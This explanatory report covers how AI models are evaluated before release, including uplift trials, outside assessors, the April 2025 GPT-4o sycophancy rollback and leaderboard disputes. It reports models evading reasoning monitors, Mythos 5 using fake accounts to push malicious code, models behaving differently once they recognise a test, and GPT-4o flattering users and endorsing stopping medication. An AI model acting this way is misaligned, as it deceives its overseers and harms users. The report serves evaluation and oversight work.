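The evidence for the release was mixed. GPT-6 Astra was harder to misuse than the previous model and broke fewer safety restrictions in tests. But it was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI monitors for signs of bad behaviour, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when instructed to. OpenAI responded partly by extending its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools. Six days after publishing the report, the company added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

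### What outside assessors add

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, tests leading models before and after release as an outside assessor with no product to launch. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, developers then work with AISI to strengthen their safeguards.

AISI can also measure how long its experts need to defeat a safeguard, which is more informative than recording only that they succeeded. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The safeguards still failed, but a casual attacker would be more likely to give up. These times depend on the testers' skill, and a one-hour test of the newer model might have found no way past its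 safeguards.

Independent assessors may also interpret the same evidence differently. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. The improvement should continue after release if it came from training, but might not if the newer models had simply recognised the test.

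Companies can often choose whether to submit a model for outside testing. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, which it had never bypassed before. A voluntary system therefore can't guarantee that outsiders will test the models that most need it.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They don't have to do this if a model is similar to one they have already shown to be acceptably safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

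Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators who audit systems for the companies that make them. An evaluator who wants repeat business may hesitate to deliver bad news. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. Standards should help customers recognise qualified evaluators, but those evaluators can still depend on their clients for income.

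### Whose idea of harm counts

Red teamers mostly find the kinds of failure they know how to look for. NIST ran its pilot only in English, for instance, so it couldn't test whether an application was less safe in Spanish. A developer can recruit people with different languages, jobs and experiences of harm, and ask them to report problems outside their assigned task. Automated attackers can then try many variations of what those people find. None of this guarantees full coverage, so developers also need to keep testing after release.

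Expertise also affects the ratings. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, gives clinical questions to a clinician and has a child-safety practitioner calibrate the severity of grooming and predation. A panel of 30 parents handles the remaining risks. All of them must judge an answer from the point of view of the people at risk, who may not be the ones asking. A parent researching a diet might welcome detailed advice that would be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder.

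Annotators in *CAREBench* disagreed on 35 of 120 comparisons between two answers (29.2%). Schwartz and colleagues argue that people's ideas of "helpful" and "harmful" vary with their culture, values, circumstances and purpose. An answer that suits one person could therefore be dangerous for another.

A majority vote is a poor way to settle disagreements between raters with different expertise. If two parents approve an answer that one clinician recognises as encouraging self-harm, the harmful answer passes 2–1. Letting only clinicians decide avoids this problem, but they may know less than parents about how children use chatbots. Developers can keep each group's ratings separate and ask raters for their reasons when they disagree about serious harm. They should settle factual questions with evidence and report differences in values to the people who decide on the release.

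Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Drawing on tests before release, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, says AI agents' awareness of tests is rising and warns that a model capable of deceiving its evaluators could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it once was of how a model will behave later.

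*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

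## How do trials with human participants measure whether a model raises a risk?

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people complete a task. They let only some participants use the model, and experts grade what everyone produces. An expert's judgment that a model's answer is accurate, detailed and dangerous doesn't show what another person could do with it. A beginner may not know what to ask next, may miss a single wrong step among many correct ones, or may lack the manual skill that the instructions assume. The same information may also be easy to find with a web search, in which case the model adds little.

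Developers need these trials more now that models score highly on cheaper tests. Epoch AI, a research group, shows that models quickly approached perfect scores on most published question-and-answer tests of biological risk, well above the scores of human experts. A low score used to be good evidence of safety, since a model can't teach what it doesn't know, but a high score doesn't show whether the model's knowledge would help a novice.

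"Uplift" means the change in people's performance that results from access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word suggests an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always support. A model that gives confident but wrong advice could make people do worse.

### How researchers design a trial

To test whether a model would help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, researchers substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills. They define success in advance so that they can't pick a convenient definition after seeing the results. The task has to be hard enough that few people manage it unaided, but not so hard that almost everyone fails even with the model's help.

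Researchers recruit novices to test whether a model increases the number of people who could cause harm, and experts to test whether it makes capable people more dangerous. They then randomly assign participants to groups with or without access to the model. If participants could choose, the most motivated might all pick the model, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift from the model.

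The comparison group normally has internet access, because a real attacker would have it. Keeping that group from using AI is difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants can use a chatbot after hours, and that people in different groups may swap information. These can all make the groups more alike and hide uplift. The group with AI often gets a version of the model without its usual safeguards, because the developer wants to know how much the model could help someone who had got past them.

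Graders shouldn't know which group produced the work they are grading. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave each participant a secret code. Two couriers who took no part in the grading or analysis collected the samples, and the team mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them. But participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may become discouraged.

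Finally, the researchers compare the groups' success rates, counting people who gave up. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 participants in their main comparison, although 25 had left early or missed too many sessions. Leaving out people who quit could bias the result if, for example, having a chatbot stops discouraged people from quitting.

### Calculating uplift

In an invented trial, 6 of 40 novices succeed with the internet alone (15%) and 10 of 40 succeed with the model as well (25%). Uplift can be a difference or a ratio:

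difference = 25% − 15% = 10 percentage points

ratio = 25% / 15% = 1.67

The difference shows how many more people would succeed, in this case 100 more out of every 1,000 who try. The ratio is more informative when success is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a difference of 0.4 percentage points, but it means five times as many successful attempts, which matters a great deal if each could kill thousands of people. A report should therefore give both the difference and the ratio, along with the original counts.

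The 95% interval for the difference is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) = 0.10 ± 0.174

The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points. The interval for their ratio, calculated on a logarithmic scale, runs from about 0.67 to 4.15. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from the model cutting the success rate by a third to roughly quadrupling it.

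If the true rates were 15% and 25%, a trial with 40 people in each group would have only about a one-in-five chance of producing a statistically significant difference. A trial would need about 250 people in each group to raise that chance to four in five.

### What recent trials found

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for making a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices on written and computer-based problems instead. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a smaller trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons or defence had to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure.

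| Trial | Participants | Time allowed | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with AI and the internet, 76 with the internet only | 39 four-hour sessions over 8 weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, with AI or with the internet only | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate | 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |
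| Anthropic | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 10 with the older Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | 16 hours | An average of 4.3 critical failures per plan with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Very small groups |

The laboratory percentages represent only four people with AI and five without. Some of the other results favoured the AI group. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled estimate is weaker evidence than a planned comparison because they added the analysis after finding that so few people had finished.

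The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study gained much more. They beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also less tightly controlled. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of following a random order, and a few found some of the questions online. Even so, the interval starts at 2.63, which leaves little doubt that AI helped.

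Both trials used models from around mid-2025, but their results are compatible because the laboratory trial required novices to carry out a task, not just give a correct written answer. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Anthropic's graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than those written with the internet alone, but none was complete, and the best still had two critical failures. The comparison between models is less reliable. In an earlier trial, biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three,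 and with about ten people in a group, a few strong or weak participants could also account for the gap.

### How a result meets a threshold

A developer's safety framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger protection. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons, and under Anthropic's September 2026 definition, a model crosses it if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

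Neither definition includes a numerical threshold for trial results, so Anthropic sets one for each trial, beyond which it would consider the result notable. For the laboratory plans, the threshold was an average below 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the 18 possible. The actual average was 4.3, which did not come close to meeting it. The company also considered automated tests, red teaming, and a second trial in which ten biologists used the model to develop scenarios for a catastrophe. The outside experts who graded the plans from that trial found none that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed.

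The outside graders judge the participants' work, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, after the company's specialists write up the evidence and colleagues comment on it. Anthropic also writes the thresholds. In April 2026 the higher one still referred to "significantly" helping dangerous groups, and Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already did so. It said it would probably revise the wording, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold. The new definition is clearer but harder for a model to meet than the old one read literally.

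In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November models, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company doesn't say what result would have crossed the higher threshold. Graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

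In the November exercises, 13 of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other also said that they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Such opinions can't replace a comparison group. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

An inconclusive result can still lead to action. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports that the company couldn't rule out dangerous uplift from its tests, so it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. That was sensible given the weak evidence, because wrongly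 declaring a model safe could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Of the seven developers that the institute examined in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants.

### How far the results carry over

Stand-in tasks leave out some of the obstacles to a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never required participants to join the tasks into one project. Anthropic notes that even a perfect written plan would leave a large gap between planning and execution. These simplifications could make a model look more dangerous than it is. Other conditions could make it look less dangerous. Hong and colleagues' participants couldn't study at home or ask anybody for help, and they had eight weeks, less time than a determined attacker would have. Since nobody can measure the real task, researchers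 can't work out how far these errors cancel out.

Participants may also use the model badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, although all participants had received four hours of training in using AI. Real novices would make the same mistakes, so a trial that estimates today's risk should include them, but it may underestimate later risk because people will learn and others will build tools that make the model easier to use.

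Developers can estimate how much participants would benefit from using the model more skillfully. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five plans on its own, with extra tools. The plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 for biologists using the model, so poor use of the model probably wasn't what limited the biologists. For a September 2026 exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease, the company paired biologists with specialists in using language models. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists.

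Trials are slow compared with AI development. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way, according to a researcher who helped run it and who writes for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model would be fairly cheap.

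This plan works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release. That isn't possible once the developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify a copy, so those models need a trial before release. Anthropic now sometimes omits uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which saves effort but relies on other tests to identify correctly which models do.

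Records of what participants did can help show whether an old result still applies. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to make a plan on a computer before doing the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so success at the manual stage could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Lack of manual skill may therefore have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. The 2025 models had often given bad advice, and newer models avoid several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

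*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, argues that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical power. Description can explain why people failed, as the notebooks did. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards must also know how large the uplift could be, which detailed accounts of a few people can't show.

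A null result, meaning no significant difference, is especially easy to misread. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that, by their later estimate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Very small trials provide even weaker evidence. If 12 randomly chosen participants all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

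For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval matters more than whether the result is statistically significant. A developer should state the largest uplift it could accept before the trial, and check afterwards whether the interval rules out anything larger. If the limit had been a doubling of the success rate, Hong and colleagues' main result would have failed this check, because their interval for the ratio extended to 2.62, which would mean a rise from 6.6% to about 17%.

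## Who decides to release a model when human signals disagree?

A model that has passed its safety tests still has to be better than the version people already use. Developers usually check this in steps. Staff try the new version first, then a small share of users, and the company releases it to everyone if nothing looks wrong. When staff and users react differently, someone at the company has to decide whose reaction matters more.

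### What staff and users judge before a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to the models in ChatGPT. It ran stored tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, as well as safety tests. Staff who design the models' behaviour also spent a lot of time talking to each new version. They called these conversations "vibe checks" and used them to judge whether the model was helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The company acknowledges that these judgements depended partly on taste.

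OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It compared the old and new versions on overall totals for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used ChatGPT.

Nobody asks the users who rate a model's answers whether the company should release it. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about a cover letter has judged one answer and hasn't seen what the same model writes to a person who has stopped taking medication. The company decides to treat thousands of such reactions as a reason to launch.

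An A/B test is good at measuring what users like. It assigns users to the old or new version at random, so a difference too large to be noise must come from the version itself. Suppose each version receives 10,000 ratings, and 85% are thumbs-up for the old version compared with 87% for the new one. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 1 to 3 percentage points, so the people who rate answers prefer the new version. But the figures don't show whether they prefer it because it is more accurate or because it flatters them. The interval is also too narrow if a few users gave many of the ratings.

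If the test goes well, the company can roll out the new version in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if something goes wrong. Larger stages expose rarer faults, but someone still has to notice them. If a serious fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a stage with 30,000 conversations will contain about three affected conversations. These hardly change the average, so a team that watches only averages can miss the fault even after it has hurt someone.

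### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before April 2025. The next update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

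Together, the changes made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI initially assessed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. This explanation fits research on how ratings train sycophancy, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the new reward from those of the other changes.

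The update did well on the stored tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and models were supposed to avoid it under the Model Spec, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured it.

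OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague objection from experienced people. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own data that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

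OpenAI's shorter statement about the same update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The updated model praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users. In one, a user described stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them. These reports show how serious the failures could be, but not how common they were.

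Each of OpenAI's checks could have found some kinds of fault:

| Check | What it could detect | What it was likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests | Wrong answers, and any behaviour that a test covered | Sycophancy, which no launch test measured |
| Staff testers | A change in manner that nobody had thought to measure | How common the problem was among users |
| Safety tests and red teaming | Help for malicious users, and bad answers about suicide or health | Flattery in ordinary conversations |
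| A/B test | Answers that users disliked, or a fall in use | Harm from answers that users enjoyed |
| Monitoring after rollout | Complaints from many kinds of users | Harm that users didn't recognise or report |

The A/B test was also less independent than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the training had worked. In its shorter statement, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback, which suggests that the test also missed delayed effects. A user may enjoy being told to quit a job but regret quitting a month later, after the test has ended.

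The testers' warning may have been less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight, because people who know a model well will probably find something odd about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers had raised similar concerns before, so outsiders can't tell how strong a warning this one was. But the company could have asked the testers for examples and had other people check them before launching.

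### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B test results were good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its A/B tests. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the model and give feedback before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

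In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept these promises. The company had published only summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Georgetown Law also listed who had authorised the April launch as an unanswered question, and in its own account OpenAI says only that "we" decided.

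OpenAI's contractors now check answers for sycophancy, which is some evidence of change, but it doesn't show whether a bad result would stop a launch. The most convincing evidence would be a record of updates that OpenAI delayed or cancelled because testers objected to the model's behaviour, even though users liked it.

### How Google Search combines raters and live users

Google has been combining paid raters with live experiments for much longer. In a side-by-side experiment, a rater sees two sets of results for the same search, one with a proposed change and one without, and says which is better and why. Google has more than 10,000 raters around the world, who work from public guidelines.

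Google usually starts live experiments with 0.1% of people, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. It compares their behaviour with a control group's, looking at what they click on, how long they take to click, and how often they abandon a search. Experienced engineers and data scientists then review the rater and user results together and decide whether to launch. Google also used its raters and side-by-side tests before launching AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results.

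In July 2026 Google's page still gave the counts for 2023 as its latest. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* has the counts for 2016:

| | 2016 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 130,336 | 719,326 | 5.5 times |
| Side-by-side experiments with raters | 18,015 | 124,942 | 6.9 times |
| Live experiments with users | 9,800 | 16,871 | 1.7 times |
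| Launches | 1,653 | 4,781 | 2.9 times |

Google has therefore expanded its use of raters much faster than its use of live experiments. The counts don't cover how often raters and users disagreed, or what Google did in those cases.

Google uses raters' scores to help train the systems that rank pages, so a rater's judgement of one page can help change how Google ranks many others. Google says the scores "do not directly impact ranking", which is true in the sense that a low score doesn't push down the page that received it. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), from the US government's antitrust case against Google, lists six parts of the ranking system that had learned from raters' scores. Oard was the government's expert, but he adapted the list from a slide by Google's expert. PPC Land reports testimony that one of these systems, RankEmbed, used 70 days of search logs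 as well as raters' scores.

This creates the same problem as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings. On Google's main rater-based measure, Google scored 3.9 points higher than Microsoft's Bing. That is a large lead compared with the effect of removing Wikipedia entirely, which a Google executive testified would lower Google's score by about half a point. Oard argued that the comparison exaggerated Google's lead because Google had trained on these ratings and Bing hadn't. The raters had also seen the results as they appear on a phone, while an internal Google document from 2020 described the two search engines as comparable on desktop computers. Oard's slides don't estimate how much of the lead these problems explain.

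Other internal documents list raters' weaknesses. Raters may not understand technical searches, can't accurately judge how popular something is, and tend to undervalue fresh results. For example, on the day of a terrorist attack in Nice, people who searched for "nice pictures" mostly wanted news and pictures from the French city, but a rater without that context would expect attractive photographs. Google could detect the change in what people wanted from the previous 24 hours of users' clicks and other actions, which reached its systems within about ten minutes.

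In that case, users' behaviour revealed something raters would have missed. With GPT-4o, the staff testers noticed a problem that users' ratings had hidden. A company that always trusted one group over the other would have got one of these cases wrong.

### How public votes become a ranking

Developers also compare their models on public rankings, where the evaluators are volunteers no developer chose. The best known is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie.

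Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that also turns raters' comparisons into rewards. On the scale commonly used for such rankings, the scores predict the chance of a win like this:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

If A beats B in 60% of votes, A's score should be about 70 points higher than B's. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the formula puts A about 141 points above C and predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if the two have never been compared. That prediction could be wrong if, for example, C is good at the kind of request that A handles badly.

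Small differences in score mean very little. In the ranking for the week ending 6 September 2026, reported by 凤凰网, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points (±5), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 (±4). A two-point lead corresponds to a 50.3% win rate, and the margins of error are too wide to tell which model was ahead. All of the top ten scored at least 1492, so the leader's expected win rate against the tenth was only about 52%.

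### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Arena of giving large companies an unfair advantage. The researchers found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the ranking, and they disclosed this.

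To show why private testing matters, *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which the same model was secretly entered twice on LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error, roughly ±20 points, overlapped.

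This reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection. A company that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. If it entered 27 identical models, the top scorer would on average score about two standard errors too high, which is roughly the 95% margin of error. Luck alone would add about 20 points if that margin were ±20, but only about 5 if it were ±5.

The operators had a stronger case on the size of the effect. In their simulation, Singh and colleagues assumed how much the versions varied in quality instead of measuring it on Arena. Their paper also gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

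New votes correct for a lucky score, but not for a company choosing or training a model to please voters. In another test, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097 even though the company's own tests had rated them similarly. LMArena considers it a benefit that the site helps companies find their best model. That view is reasonable if voters reward what other users need, but a company could also choose the version whose style wins votes.

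Singh and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of data from Arena. When 70% of the training data came from Arena, a model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other kinds of tasks. LMArena pointed out that the related test used an AI judge and only 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its results closely track Arena's, but the two sets of results might differ for a model trained on Arena data.

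Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a claim that open models received under 9% of the data, saying their share was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be brings the share to 38.6% in Singh and colleagues' own figures.

They also warned that a company could submit one version to the ranking and release another, citing press coverage of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its rules as of April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that a model ranked shortly before release is the same one they will release. Arena removes the score if the released model is different. It treats scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

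Companies can still test several versions and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena's changes should remove most of the benefit of luck, but readers can't see how many versions a company tried.

Arena also now earns money from the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June 2026. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that others can check the results. Its income from the companies it ranks is a good reason to publish the private tests too, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers.

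### Do users rate the model or what they expected?

Arena hides the models' names because reputation can affect people's judgement. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested how strong this effect is in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They recruited 162 people in the United States and assigned each person one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Before starting, each participant saw a page describing a model from the same family. The description was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest.

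The participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a job application message, and invent funny phrases from sets of letters. They rated the model before and after these tasks, and GPT-5 graded what they produced.

The descriptions shaped people's expectations as intended. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its usefulness and ease of use at 4.21 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.96 for those who expected a weaker one. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. These gaps narrowed after people used the model but didn't close, even though those with high expectations were using weaker models on average. Their models were weaker because a model could be described as stronger than it was only if its family included a stronger one.

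The descriptions had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, while better models did produce better work. Yet the quality of participants' work didn't significantly predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor:

| Possible predictor of a change in opinion | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
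| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Greater confidence in working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A value of 0.47 means that a participant one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their opinion by 0.47 standard deviations more. Every row except the first is statistically significant.

These results don't justify ignoring performance. GPT-5's grades correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human graders, who agreed with one another no better. A measure this noisy could easily hide a real effect of quality on opinions. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's opinion of it has improved, so a strong link between the two is not very surprising.

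Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public rankings, but they didn't test blind votes. Hiding the models' names should remove much of the effect, except where voters recognise a model by its style. An A/B test should also be fairly safe from the effect if users don't know which version they have, because both groups will have similar expectations.

Volunteers in OpenAI's planned alpha phase know they are trying something new and may want it to be better, so their feedback is more vulnerable to bias. The company could correct for this by giving some volunteers the old version without telling anyone who has which. If both groups praised their model equally, the praise would be weak evidence that the update was an improvement.

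### Rules for combining the signals

The simplest rule is a veto, which lets any one check stop a launch. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, moves in this direction. A veto prevents a popular feature from outweighing a serious harm, but it also stops good updates. If five independent checks each wrongly object to 5% of good updates, the company will block about 23% of them:

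1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

Vetoes can also make people less willing to object. A tester who knows that a vague worry will cancel months of colleagues' work may not mention it. A company can reduce this problem by reserving the veto for severe harms and giving testers another way to report weaker concerns.

In a weighted judgement, a person or committee considers all the evidence together. This suits small faults and real trade-offs, such as an update that is more accurate but slower. OpenAI also approved the April update this way. It is hard to weigh a few people's unease against a precise percentage from thousands of users, even if the percentage measures the wrong thing, and the people deciding may have a launch date to meet. They should write down beforehand what each check can detect and what result would change their minds. Otherwise they can adjust the weights afterwards to justify the launch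 they wanted.

A company can also pause to run another test, which is the best choice when answering a specific question could settle the disagreement. OpenAI could have written 200 conversations in which users described bad plans or false beliefs, then had raters compare the old and new models without knowing which was which. If the old model endorsed 10% of the plans and beliefs and the new one 25%, the difference of 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, would be clear enough to act on. Pausing without a new question would probably just produce more of the same favourable ratings.

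Waiting also has a downside, because users keep the old version with its faults. A week's delay matters little for a change in personality but could matter a lot for an update that corrects dangerous medical advice. The company also has to consider how much of the harm from a bad release it could reverse. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the withdrawn version's advice.

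## How do organisations check a model in their own work?

Even after a developer has judged a model good enough to release, the hospitals, firms and public agencies that adopt it have to find out whether the model works with their own users, cases and software. Their results can be very different from the developer's. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is near them. The glasses combined a leading model for locating people with a face recogniser that had been over 90% accurate in earlier tests. On realistic images, in which people didn't always face the camera, the whole system recognised only 10% of the people.

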